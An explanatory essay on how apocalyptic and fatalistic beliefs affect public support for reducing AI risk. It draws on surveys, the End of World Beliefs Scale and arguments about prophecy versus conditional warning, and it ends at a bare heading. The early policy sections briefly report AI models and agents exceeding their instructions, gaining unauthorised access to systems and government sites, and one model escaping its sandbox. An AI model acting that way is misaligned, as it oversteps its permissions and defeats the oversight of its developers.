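# How apocalyptic and fatalistic beliefs affect public support for reducing AI risk

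## The question and what is being measured

Apocalyptic belief is the expectation that the world, or human civilisation, will end, from religious or secular causes. Two opposite predictions can be made about how it affects public support for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that people who expect doom will demand protection. Somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason than most to want strict rules for the companies that build it, and should accept greater sacrifices to get them. The second prediction is that people who expect doom will give up, because safety rules are inconvenient and have no benefit if the end is coming anyway.

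Both predictions have supporters. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the website of a campaign for a global slowdown of AI, warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity and places a form to sign next to the warning. That layout makes sense only if fear moves people to act. By contrast, the University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a news release on research by Matthew Billet and colleagues, states that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. This may or may not carry over to AI.

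Much of the disagreement is about fatalism, the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Someone who thinks extinction is very likely is not a fatalist if they think people could prevent it.

### Why AI counts as a possible cause of extinction

The main argument concerns loss of control. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement to the US government. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. If this produced several generations of models faster than people could check them, the latest might have aims that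 nobody chose and abilities that nobody could match, and the worst possible outcome would be human extinction. Misuse is a separate worry. For example, a capable enough model might help someone make a biological weapon.

AI models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. These incidents are evidence that models sometimes act outside the limits their developers set. They are far less severe than human extinction, and people who accept that they happened still disagree about whether such incidents lead to it.

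### Risk mitigation at the end of 2026

Risk mitigation here means measures to make an AI catastrophe less likely or less harmful. As of early December 2026, the measures under debate in the United States are safety standards, outside auditors, incident reporting, and slowing or halting development.

Safety standards set out what a developer has to do when it trains and releases a model, and the argument is largely over who should write them. In November, the Governor of California published recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for every AI developer (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. The recommendations are not yet law. At the federal level, the companies still write their own standards. Six of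 them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. These standards cover controls meant to, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

The same six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. The promise implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work, as the journalist Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

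Incident reporting is the most settled of the four because it is already compulsory in some places. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES runs a confidential portal for both developers and members of the public, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws passed in New York and Illinois. A federal reporting system is in preparation, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

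The California definition is narrow, however. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some kinds of deception by a model count without any injury. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law.

Slowing or halting development can mean anything from one company's short pause to a treaty. The clearest recent example is OpenAI's pause in September 2026, when it stopped training its most advanced models after its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was the company's second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The earlier one,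 in August, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

A company can end that kind of pause whenever it likes. Team Human wants governments to agree on a slowdown, and wants nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It argues that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

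These differences matter when interpreting surveys. Someone who is sure that AI will destroy civilisation might dismiss audits as absurdly inadequate and consider a halt essential. Someone else might support incident reporting without thinking about the end of the world. The California law gives them good reason to, because its threshold for "catastrophic risk" is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. That is the scale of a plane crash or a large fire. We cannot tell from a poll showing majority support for "AI regulation" which measure or which danger people have in mind.

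### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Perceived risk is how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. Concern is how much the prospect troubles them. Policy support means saying in a survey that they favour a policy. Political action means doing something to help it pass, such as voting for it, donating, signing a petition or contacting a representative.

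People who rate the danger as high may not be worried, people who are worried may not want rules, and people who want rules may not be ready to campaign for them. Newspaper reports often assume that each of these follows from the one before. The project description for *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute study of public views on human extinction, raises the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. Such people would not be worried even if they rated the risk as high. Similarly, Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe that they have a personal part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate global threats that distress others.

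People can also worry about AI without supporting a policy to reduce its risks. They may distrust the government that would enforce the rule, or think the rule useless. Those who do express support may never act on it, because answering a survey takes only seconds. In a typical question, from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The Team Human form asks for a name, an email address and a postcode, so that the campaign can send the signature to the signer's representative. Signing is a small act, but far fewer people will do it than will answer 6 or 7 on a survey.

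The two predictions differ only towards the end of this sequence. If expecting doom makes people demand protection, then perceived risk, concern, support and action should all be high. If it makes them give up, perceived risk will be just as high, and concern may be too, but support or action will be low. Even a study with a large sample therefore cannot show which prediction is right if it measures only how likely and how frightening people find an AI catastrophe.

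Few studies measure the outcomes separately. The ORI project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, will separately measure risk perceptions, how much people think action is needed (including what they would give up on other problems), policy preferences and intentions. Its investigators call it the first systematic study of the subject, and it runs until April 2028.

### What each kind of evidence can show

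Most of the evidence on this question consists of survey correlations, which show that two answers tend to go together. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 and found that those who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. This fits the first prediction, but the same correlation would appear if people who already liked regulation came to describe AI as dangerous, or if a third factor produced both attitudes.

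Such a third factor is a confounder. In the United States, evangelical Christians are often Republicans, so a difference between evangelicals and everyone else may really be a difference between parties. In an invented example, 54% of evangelicals and 62% of other people favour a certain rule, so evangelical belief seems to lower support by 8 points. But 80% of the evangelicals and 40% of the other people are Republicans, the rest are Democrats, and 50% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats favour the rule, whatever their religion. Those figures produce exactly 54% and 62%, so party accounts for the whole gap.

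"Controlling for" party means comparing evangelical Republicans with other Republicans, and evangelical Democrats with other Democrats. In the invented example, the gap then disappears. Statistical models do this for many factors at once. Lundgren and Tallberg's model controls for age, gender, education, income, occupation, political ideology, knowledge of AI, and trust in government and in technology firms. It does not control for religion, so religious belief could still explain some of the link between perceived risk and support.

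Researchers can control only for what they have measured, and they can also control for too much. If evangelical churches lead some members to become Republicans, then party is one way religion affects opinion, and controlling for it hides that part of the effect.

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of confounders. Researchers randomly assign what each participant sees, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Lundgren and Tallberg included such an experiment in their survey. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked them to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety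 first rather than innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%.

Those 12 points are an effect size, which measures how big a difference is. Statistical significance is a separate matter of whether chance alone could easily have produced the difference. In a sample of 14,000, even a trivial gap can be significant. The effect of putting government in charge was also significant, but only about a quarter as large as the effect of safety. In China, with some 2,000 respondents, the preference for safety pointed the same way as elsewhere but missed the usual threshold for significance. This result is weak evidence that the Chinese public prefers safety, and it does not show that the preference is absent.

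In the experiment, people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but this part of the result is a correlation, because the researchers assigned proposals at random and could not assign beliefs. To test whether expecting doom changes support, they would have to change the expectation itself, for example by giving half the participants a doom message (one that presents catastrophe as very likely or certain) and the other half a neutral text. Even then, a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for a belief held since childhood, and researchers usually measure the outcome with another survey question.

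Historical records of religious groups that expected the end on a particular date can provide some evidence that surveys and experiments lack, because they can show what people did over months or years and what they sacrificed. One well-documented case can refute the claim that believers always give up, or the claim that they always act. It cannot establish how common the behaviour is, because there is no comparison group and the groups that were written about were probably unusual. Such cases are also hard to apply to AI, because people who awaited a divine judgement could not have prevented it by voting for a law.

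## How beliefs about the end of the world differ

Most earlier research on apocalyptic belief asked only whether people thought the end was near, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. That question puts very different people into one group. Someone waiting for Christ's return and someone who expects a nuclear war will both say yes, although only one may be looking forward to it. If one supports a safety measure and the other opposes it, their answers cancel out, and a researcher who compares "believers" with everyone else may conclude that the belief makes no difference.

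Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan tried to distinguish between beliefs about the end of the world in *End of world beliefs are common*, published in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology in March 2026.

In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some people use "end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Others mean the physical destruction of the Earth, for instance by a comet. An AI catastrophe would fit extinction or collapse much better than the physical destruction of the Earth.

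Some definitions of apocalyptic belief also include fatalism, so they can't be used to test whether people who expect disaster give up. For example, a University of Michigan blog post describes an "apocalyptic mindset" as the belief that America's future is bleak and uncontrollable.

### The five dimensions

Billet's team developed and tested a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, in six pilot studies of 2,079 university students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. The scale has 25 items, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), and its five dimensions were distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death.

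Closeness is how soon a person expects the end. Human causation (the researchers' term is "anthropogenic causality") is how much they think humans will cause it. Divine causation ("theogenic causality") is how much they think God or another supernatural force will cause it. Personal control is how much influence they feel they have over the end. The fifth dimension, emotional valence, is whether they think the end will ultimately be good or bad.

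Human and divine causation are scored separately because people can believe in both. For example, someone may think that God has decreed the end and that humans will carry it out with weapons. In the main survey, religious and nonreligious people agreed to a similar extent that humans would play a part. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five dimensions, including both kinds of causation.

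Personal control is narrower than whether the end is avoidable, though the two are easy to confuse. An earlier version of the paper's abstract lists "Is it avoidable?" among the questions on which end-of-world stories differ. A person who is sure that governments could prevent a catastrophe by acting together, but who feels that their own influence is close to zero, would score low on personal control without being a fatalist.

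Three imagined people show how the scale works: an evangelical Christian who expects the Rapture (when Christ takes believers up to heaven), a climate activist, and an AI researcher who expects AI to cause human extinction. Their scores are guesses.

| Dimension | Evangelical | Climate activist | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | High | Medium | Very high |
| Human causation | Medium | Very high | Very high |
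| Divine causation | Very high | Very low | Very low |
| Personal control | Low | Medium | Medium |
| The end will be good | High | Very low | Very low |

The evangelical's scores roughly follow the survey, in which evangelicals had the highest averages of any Christian group for closeness, divine causation and a good end. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of religion and climate risk, cites similar evidence from research on mostly young evangelical undergraduates who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction. The score for personal control is the least certain, because an evangelical who believes that missionary work will hasten Christ's return would score higher.

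The activist and the researcher score almost the same on this scale, though they might disagree strongly about which danger should get the money. Both blame humans, but the five dimensions do not measure which human activity they blame. The researcher's score also does not show that the researcher fears AI would pursue aims nobody chose, even though people would build it.

### How common the beliefs are

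The main survey, conducted in mid-2025, covered 1,409 American adults with a mean age of 50. They were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims or people with no religion. The team preregistered the study by making their hypotheses and analysis plan public before collecting the data, which stops researchers from presenting unexpected results as predictions.

Of the participants, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, according to *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime* (Felton, 2026), on the news site IFLScience. In a simple random sample of this size, sampling error would be about 2.4 percentage points either way. But the researchers set out to recruit from six religious groups, including Jews and Muslims, who are small minorities in the United States. If Muslims made up a larger share of the sample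 than of the population, and the researchers didn't correct for this, the national figure could be somewhat lower.

A 2022 Pew Research Center survey found that 39% of respondents believed humanity was "living in the end times". The surveys asked different questions, so this figure doesn't show that apocalyptic belief has fallen since then. Some Christians use "end times" for the whole period since Christ's first coming, and can believe they are living in it without expecting it to end in their lifetimes.

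Younger people were generally more likely to hold end-of-world beliefs. But among evangelicals these beliefs were no weaker in older people, and among Muslims they may have been slightly stronger. Nonreligious people scored lowest on believing that the end is near and that a divine power will cause it, and they did not expect anything good to come of it. Some nonreligious people do foresee a disastrous end, but the typical nonreligious American in this survey did not think it was close.

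Political orientation and demographics explained little of the difference in people's end-of-world beliefs. Felton quotes the paper as finding that political orientation and socioeconomic status each explained less than 6% of the variance, a measure of how much people's answers differ, and that ethnicity and gender each explained less than 2%.

Confounding by politics alone is unlikely to explain a strong link between a single end-of-world belief and how people respond to risk. An explained variance of 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between politics and a belief. Suppose politics also had a correlation of 0.5 with people's responses to a risk, which would be high. If nothing else connected the belief to the response, politics would produce a correlation between them of 0.24 × 0.5, or 0.12, which would explain only about 1.4% of the variance in responses.

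### What each belief predicted

After completing the scale, each participant read about one of five categories of global risk, which the researchers assigned at random. The categories came from the World Economic Forum:

- economic, such as a debt crisis or the collapse of supply chains
- environmental, such as natural disasters
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war
- societal, such as a pandemic
- technological, such as AI or disinformation

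Participants then rated how severe the risk was and how willing they were to tolerate its harmful effects. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it. The researchers named three such actions: spending 10% of US gross domestic product (GDP) on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and the existing social order.

People who thought the end was close rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people who expect doom will give up. It also counts against earlier research suggesting that such believers care less about the future, as Billet argues in *Apocalypse now?*, a release from UC Irvine, where Billet now works. The survey did not measure motivation, so the University of British Columbia's (UBC's) statement that climate dread saps young people's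 motivation is not one of its findings. The survey's closest measure, support for extreme action, was higher among people who thought the end was close, which is the opposite of what UBC's statement would suggest.

People who believed that humans are causing the end of the world also saw the risks as more severe. It is less clear whether they were more supportive of extreme action. Felton reports that they were. The two universities' releases report more support among people who believe that the end is near *and* that humans are causing it, but the belief that the end is near might alone explain that support. Petrova and StudyFinds link belief in human causation only to the perception of risk.

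The belief that God will cause the end of the world was the only one that predicted less support for extreme action. None of these accounts reports that people who held this belief saw the risks as less severe. If they did not, the result is what we would expect from people who accept that a danger exists but think it is not up to humans to prevent it. This difference between beliefs also means that averages for "end-times believers" can be misleading, since many of them believe both that the end is close and that God will bring it about.

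Suppose, for illustration, that a high score for closeness adds 4 points to support for extreme action, a belief that the end will be good adds 3, and a high score for divine causation subtracts 6. The imagined evangelical, who scores high on all three, would be 1 point above the average. A survey that recorded only whether people were evangelical would show almost no difference in support, even though each belief had an effect. An evangelical who also thought the end was close and good, but did not score high on divine causation, would be 7 points above the average.

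People who felt they had some personal control over the end of the world were more willing to accept dramatic interventions by government and in the economy, Billet says in the UC Irvine release. They were also more willing to tolerate risk, according to StudyFinds. These findings are compatible, because people who feel able to do something about a danger may find it easier to live with.

StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs together explained about 15% of the variance in how severe people thought a risk was and about 16% of the variance in how much risk they would tolerate. This is a fairly strong relationship for a survey of attitudes, but it is still a poor guide to individuals. If people's ratings of a risk typically differed from the average by 20 points on a 100-point scale, guesses based on their end-of-world beliefs would still typically be wrong by about 18 points. StudyFinds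 doesn't report the variance explained for extreme action, the outcome closest to policy support.

StudyFinds also writes that these beliefs predicted responses to risk better than political affiliation or income did. End-of-world beliefs were among the strongest predictors in a model that also included political orientation, cultural worldviews, personal experience of the risk and community norms. However, StudyFinds sets the 15% and 16% beside a 6% figure for politics, which is the share of variance in *end-of-world beliefs* that politics explained. It does not show how well politics predicts what people think about a risk.

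### People who welcome the end

People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more willing to tolerate risk, as one would expect. They were also more willing to support extreme action to deal with the risk. This seems odd, because it is hard to see why someone who welcomes the end would spend a tenth of the economy on delaying it.

The researchers called the result puzzling. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking explained it, in case these people were extreme in general, but neither did.

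The tolerance is the easier part to explain, if Billet is right that expecting a utopia helps people bear threats. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), an older set of five studies, gives this some support. In the first two studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted an article predicting the end of humanity less than people without that belief did. The researchers concluded that the belief protected believers psychologically from the threat.

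The protection was not general, however. In the other three studies, thoughts of "symbolic immortality", which usually means living on through one's children, work or nation, made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. This makes sense if symbolic immortality depends on people surviving to remember the dead. But accepting an article about extinction differs from tolerating a risk, and these findings do not explain why people who welcome the end would support martial law.

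The explanation may be that the list of extreme actions includes overthrowing the government. Someone who expects a better world to follow the collapse of this one might support that action because they want the existing social order overthrown, without caring much whether it reduces the risk. Controlling for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking would not rule this out, because a person can want to tear down the social order without being a fundamentalist or a conspiracy theorist. Comparing responses to the three actions would test this explanation. If it is right, people who welcome the end should be more supportive than others of overthrowing the government, but no more supportive of spending 10% of GDP.

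A more mundane possibility is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever statement a survey contains. Someone with this habit might agree that the end will be good, that the risk is tolerable and that martial law is justified, without noticing any tension between them. Researchers can reduce the problem by reversing the wording of some items, so that a person who agrees with everything scores near the middle.

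### Limits of the evidence for AI

The researchers randomly assigned only which risk each person read about, so the links between belief and response are still correlations. The links remained after controls for neuroticism and political conservatism, but an unmeasured trait could explain them.

Fear of AI may also lead to apocalyptic beliefs. Someone who reads alarming news about AI might conclude first that AI is dangerous, and then that the end is near and humans will cause it. A similar explanation is less plausible for the belief that God will end the world, since few people come to believe this as a result of opposing martial law.

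The results for perceived risk are also partly circular, because anyone who says that humans will soon destroy the world has more or less said that some danger caused by humans is severe. The results for extreme action are more informative, since a person can think a danger is severe and still reject martial law.

Only Americans answered the questions about risk. The total of more than 3,400 people often given in news reports includes the Canadian and American participants in the pilot studies. According to the UBC release, Canadians think about the end of the world in similar ways, but the researchers did not directly test whether Canadians' beliefs influence how they respond to risks. The six groups also leave out traditions in which worlds end and begin again in cycles.

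For AI, the effective sample is much smaller still, because dividing 1,409 people among five categories leaves about 280 who judged technological risk. At that size, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.12 in either direction, compared with about 0.05 for the full sample. The study could easily miss a weak link between, say, belief in divine causation and support for action on technology. Splitting the 280 into six equal religious groups would leave fewer than 50 people in each.

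Those 280 participants rated a category whose examples included both AI and disinformation. A participant thinking of fake news might have rated it as severe without believing that AI could kill anyone. The paper's abstract and the news accounts give only combined results for the five risks, so they do not show whether the pattern for technology matches the pattern for, say, pandemics.

Pooling the categories could also hide how belief in human causation relates to concern about AI. Billet gives the example of a person who believes that humans are causing the apocalypse through climate change and therefore responds differently to environmental policy. Such a participant had a one in five chance of reading about environmental risks. If the researchers had assigned them to technology instead, their belief in human causation might have had little to do with their answer. The link between this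 belief and concern about AI could be stronger than the pooled result among people who think AI will be involved in the apocalypse, and weaker among everyone else.

Extreme action also goes far beyond any measure now under debate for AI. A person could oppose martial law and spending ten per cent of US GDP (about three trillion dollars a year) and still want every AI company to hire an outside auditor. According to UC Irvine's release, people who put the end in God's hands were less likely to support "preventive measures", but those measures were the extreme ones. The same people may oppose incident reporting just as much, or not at all. The mismatch also affects the opposite result, because someone who wants to overthrow the government is unlikely to want it to set safety standards for AI.

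## Prophecies, forecasts and conditional warnings

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could express that fear in at least three ways. "AI will wipe out humanity" is a prophecy. "There is a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity" is a forecast. "AI will wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development" is a conditional warning. A newspaper could report any of them as a prediction of doom, but only the conditional warning includes a way to prevent the catastrophe.

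Taken literally, the prophecy means that policy can achieve nothing. The forecast is compatible with any view of policy, because the risk might be 20% whatever governments do, or governments might be able to cut it to almost nothing. Under the conditional warning, a failure to act would cause the disaster, but it does not strictly follow that acting would prevent it. A doctor who tells a patient "you will die unless we operate" has not said that the operation will succeed, although many patients would hear it that way.

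The statements also differ in what would prove them wrong. A prophecy with a date is wrong if the date passes and nothing happens. A single outcome cannot refute a forecast that gives a disaster a 20% chance, since four out of five disasters with that chance should not happen. A conditional warning can be even harder to check, because if governments halt development and humanity survives, nobody finds out what would have happened had development continued.

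### Prophecies that make themselves false

In the Book of Jonah, God sends Jonah to tell the Assyrian city of Nineveh that it will be overthrown in forty days. Jonah names no condition for sparing the city, but the people fast and dress in sackcloth, and the king orders them to give up violence. God spares them because they heeded the prophecy as a warning, so its prediction turns out false.

The king of Nineveh did not take Jonah's prophecy as final, since he told his people that God might yet relent. The Book of Jeremiah states the rule: if God announces the destruction of a nation and the nation turns from evil, God will relent. Jonah knew this too, and later complains that it was why he ran away from his mission. So the wording of a prophecy does not determine how its audience will understand it. The people of Nineveh could hope for mercy and assume that the prophecy was conditional.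 Someone who reads that AI will kill everyone has no such rule to go by, and may or may not assume that the writer means "if we carry on like this".

In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2020) calls this kind of prophecy self-invalidating and contrasts it with the bulletins of Bison Futé, the French traffic forecasting service. Those bulletins describe the jams that would form if drivers kept to their plans. They are conditional warnings, so they are not wrong if drivers change their plans and the roads stay clear.

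A prophet who wants to be right must announce a future that will still come about after the audience reacts to the announcement. Dupuy calls such a prediction a "fixed point", a term borrowed from mathematics. Suppose that the chance of a disaster is 60% if people are told there is no danger, and that they respond to every 10 points of announced risk by cutting the real risk by 5 points. Announcing a 60% risk then lowers it to 30%, and announcing a 100% risk lowers it to 10%. A forecast of 40% is the only one that stays correct, because people respond to it by cutting the risk from 60% to 40%.

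Now suppose that people give up instead, so that every 10 points of announced risk raise the real risk by 3 points. Announcing certain doom then raises the risk from 60% to 90%, and the only forecast that stays correct once announced is about 86%. The numbers are invented, but the two predictions about apocalyptic belief disagree about whether hearing of doom lowers or raises the real risk.

### Tragic and comic frames

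Stephen O'Leary, in *Arguing the Apocalypse*, distinguished tragic from comic ways of telling the story of the end, with examples ranging from the nineteenth-century American preacher William Miller to the bestsellers of Hal Lindsey. In a tragic frame the end is fixed and people can at most repent or prepare for it, whereas in a comic frame they can still change the outcome. People in the comic frame, like characters in a stage comedy, are mistaken rather than wicked and may notice their mistake in time, though they may also suffer terrible losses that nobody could have prevented.

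Communication researchers have applied these frames to American press coverage of global warming, and often find both in the same article. They look partly at verbs. Saying that seas "will" submerge a city fits a tragic frame, while "could" leaves room for action. They also look at timescales, because a list of floods, famines and melting ice sheets without dates can read as though everything were happening at once, whereas a city can plan for a sea-level rise of one metre over 93 years. Feedback loops, in which warming causes more warming, usually sound tragic because at some point natural processes, rather than people, drive the change.

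An ultimatum such as "Act within ten years or face catastrophe" is a conditional warning at first, but after ten years of inaction it implies that people can no longer prevent the catastrophe.

These researchers recommend comic framing because they think tragic framing encourages resignation and helps sceptics dismiss scientists as alarmists. They may be right, but reading newspaper articles cannot show how other people react to them. The test based on verbs is also crude, because a scientist who thinks some further warming is unavoidable should write "will" even if she believes that people can decide how much more occurs beyond that.

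### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy accepts that announcing certain doom can make people give up, but doubts that a catastrophe which merely "could" happen will move them either. The alternative, which Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, sets out, runs roughly as follows:

1. People often know about a coming catastrophe without believing in it, and they do not act on what they do not believe.
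2. They picture the future as a tree of branching possibilities. A catastrophe that they prevent is only a branch that nobody took, so it never seems quite real.
3. A catastrophe becomes credible only when people see it as part of a fixed future.
4. They should therefore imagine themselves after the catastrophe, looking back on it as something that has happened.
5. Once they believe in it, they will act to stop it.

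To support the first premise, Dupuy points out that scientists had warned of global warming for more than 25 years with little effect. Another example comes from Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German saying that things that are not morally possible cannot exist. If people fail to act because they do not believe in the danger, more research into it will not convince them.

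A parable by the philosopher Günther Anders shows how a prophecy of disaster can be meant to prevent it. Noah, tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously, puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. He tells the crowd that they are the dead he is mourning. When they ask when the catastrophe happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false".

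But the carpenter's work on the ark can prevent the deaths Noah foretold only if the future is not fixed. This tension runs through Dupuy's book *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the book, quotes Dupuy as holding both that catastrophes are "ineluctable" and that we must predict them "so that they will not come true". Dupuy admits that prevention makes no sense in the prophet's kind of time, where an event that never happens was never possible. He also thinks that prophets succeed more easily when their listeners do not realise that the prophecy takes their reactions into account, which makes the method an odd basis for an open public campaign.

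The other objection is that treating doom as fated will make people give up. Dupuy raises it against the "collapsologists", French writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could now change its course only slightly. According to Dupuy, such announcements discourage people from acting and so make the collapse more likely. Blithe optimism has the same effect, because people who are sure that things will turn out well do not act either.

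Dupuy replies that enlightened doomsaying does not treat the catastrophe as certain. Some collapsologists attribute to him the claim that we have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if we regard it as certain. Dupuy calls this absurd and says they have confused the certain with the necessary. For Dupuy, an event becomes necessary only by happening. Once Oedipus has killed his father, it seems that he was always going to, but until then it might not have happened.

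Dupuy therefore wants people to announce a future that is both necessary and "indeterminate". It includes the catastrophe, as a deterrent, and its avoidance, so that people keep hope, but gives the catastrophe the smallest possible weight. Dupuy's model is the Cold War, when the world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence did not work and that "we lucked out". Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected us by preventing complacency.

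This reply deals with resignation better than with incoherence. Dupuy says that the weight on the catastrophe is not a probability, so it is hard to know what someone who accepted the argument would expect to happen. The reply also undercuts the third premise, because if people ignore a catastrophe that is merely possible, it is unclear why one with almost no weight would move them to act. The premise also looks too strong, since people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. A more modest psychological claim survives these objections, namely that people respond more to a danger when they can picture it as real. Researchers could test that claim, but Dupuy relies on parables and historical examples.

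### How people write about AI and extinction

The shortest of the well-known texts is the statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories, who included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is a recommendation, with no probability, date or condition. It implies only that the risk is above zero and that people can reduce it, which puts it in a comic frame. People who think the risk is 1% and people who think it is 90% could both sign it. This suited the organisers, who wanted to "open up discussion", according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The headline of the press release goes further than the statement,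 because it compares the size of the AI risk with that of nuclear war, while the statement compares only the priority each deserves.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional warning about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do not hedge about the disaster, but it follows only if someone builds the AI, which people could choose not to do. A reader's reaction will depend on whether they believe someone will build it. Readers who are sure that some company or country will do so will take the warning as a prophecy. The word "anyone" makes this conclusion easier to reach, since a halt in one country would not be enough to prevent the disaster.

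Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would save humanity from future AI systems. This is also a conditional warning, because Duleba presents a shutdown as necessary for survival without promising that it would be enough.

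Critics sometimes treat conditional warnings as prophecies. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, call MIRI's essay *The Problem* "explicitly fatalistic", yet in the same sentence they describe it as predicting catastrophe "unless" people intervene drastically. A warning that people can still prevent a catastrophe is not fatalistic. They object more convincingly that MIRI offers only one remedy, a global "off switch", and treats disaster as virtually certain without it. A reader who thinks that remedy is politically impossible is left with nothing to support and might give up.

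Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, published on April Fools' Day 2022, comes closest to a prophecy. He wrote that humanity's prospects were so poor that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Most of the post was serious, according to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by the forum user landfish.

Yet Yudkowsky told readers to keep trying. He proposed that they aim for "dignity", which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival (the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction). Each doubling of the odds earns one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second improvement adds over 160 times as much to the chance of survival. The measure gives people who expect to fail a goal they can reach, but it requires the true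 chance to be above zero, because doubling zero achieves nothing. The post combines an extreme forecast with advice to act, and it is not fatalistic in the sense used here. MIRI did not give up either, and in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) it saw "a glimmer of hope" in the growing discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers.

Landfish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but found the name depressing, since "dying with dignity" normally means accepting death. Landfish instead suggested "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly can work out which unlikely draws would still win the game and plan for one of them. In O'Leary's terms, this puts the same odds in a comic frame instead of a tragic one. Some commenters objected that nobody can list the outs for AI as a card player often can, and that people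 who wrongly think they can may do something reckless. Experiments are needed to find out whether the change of wording motivates anyone.

### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

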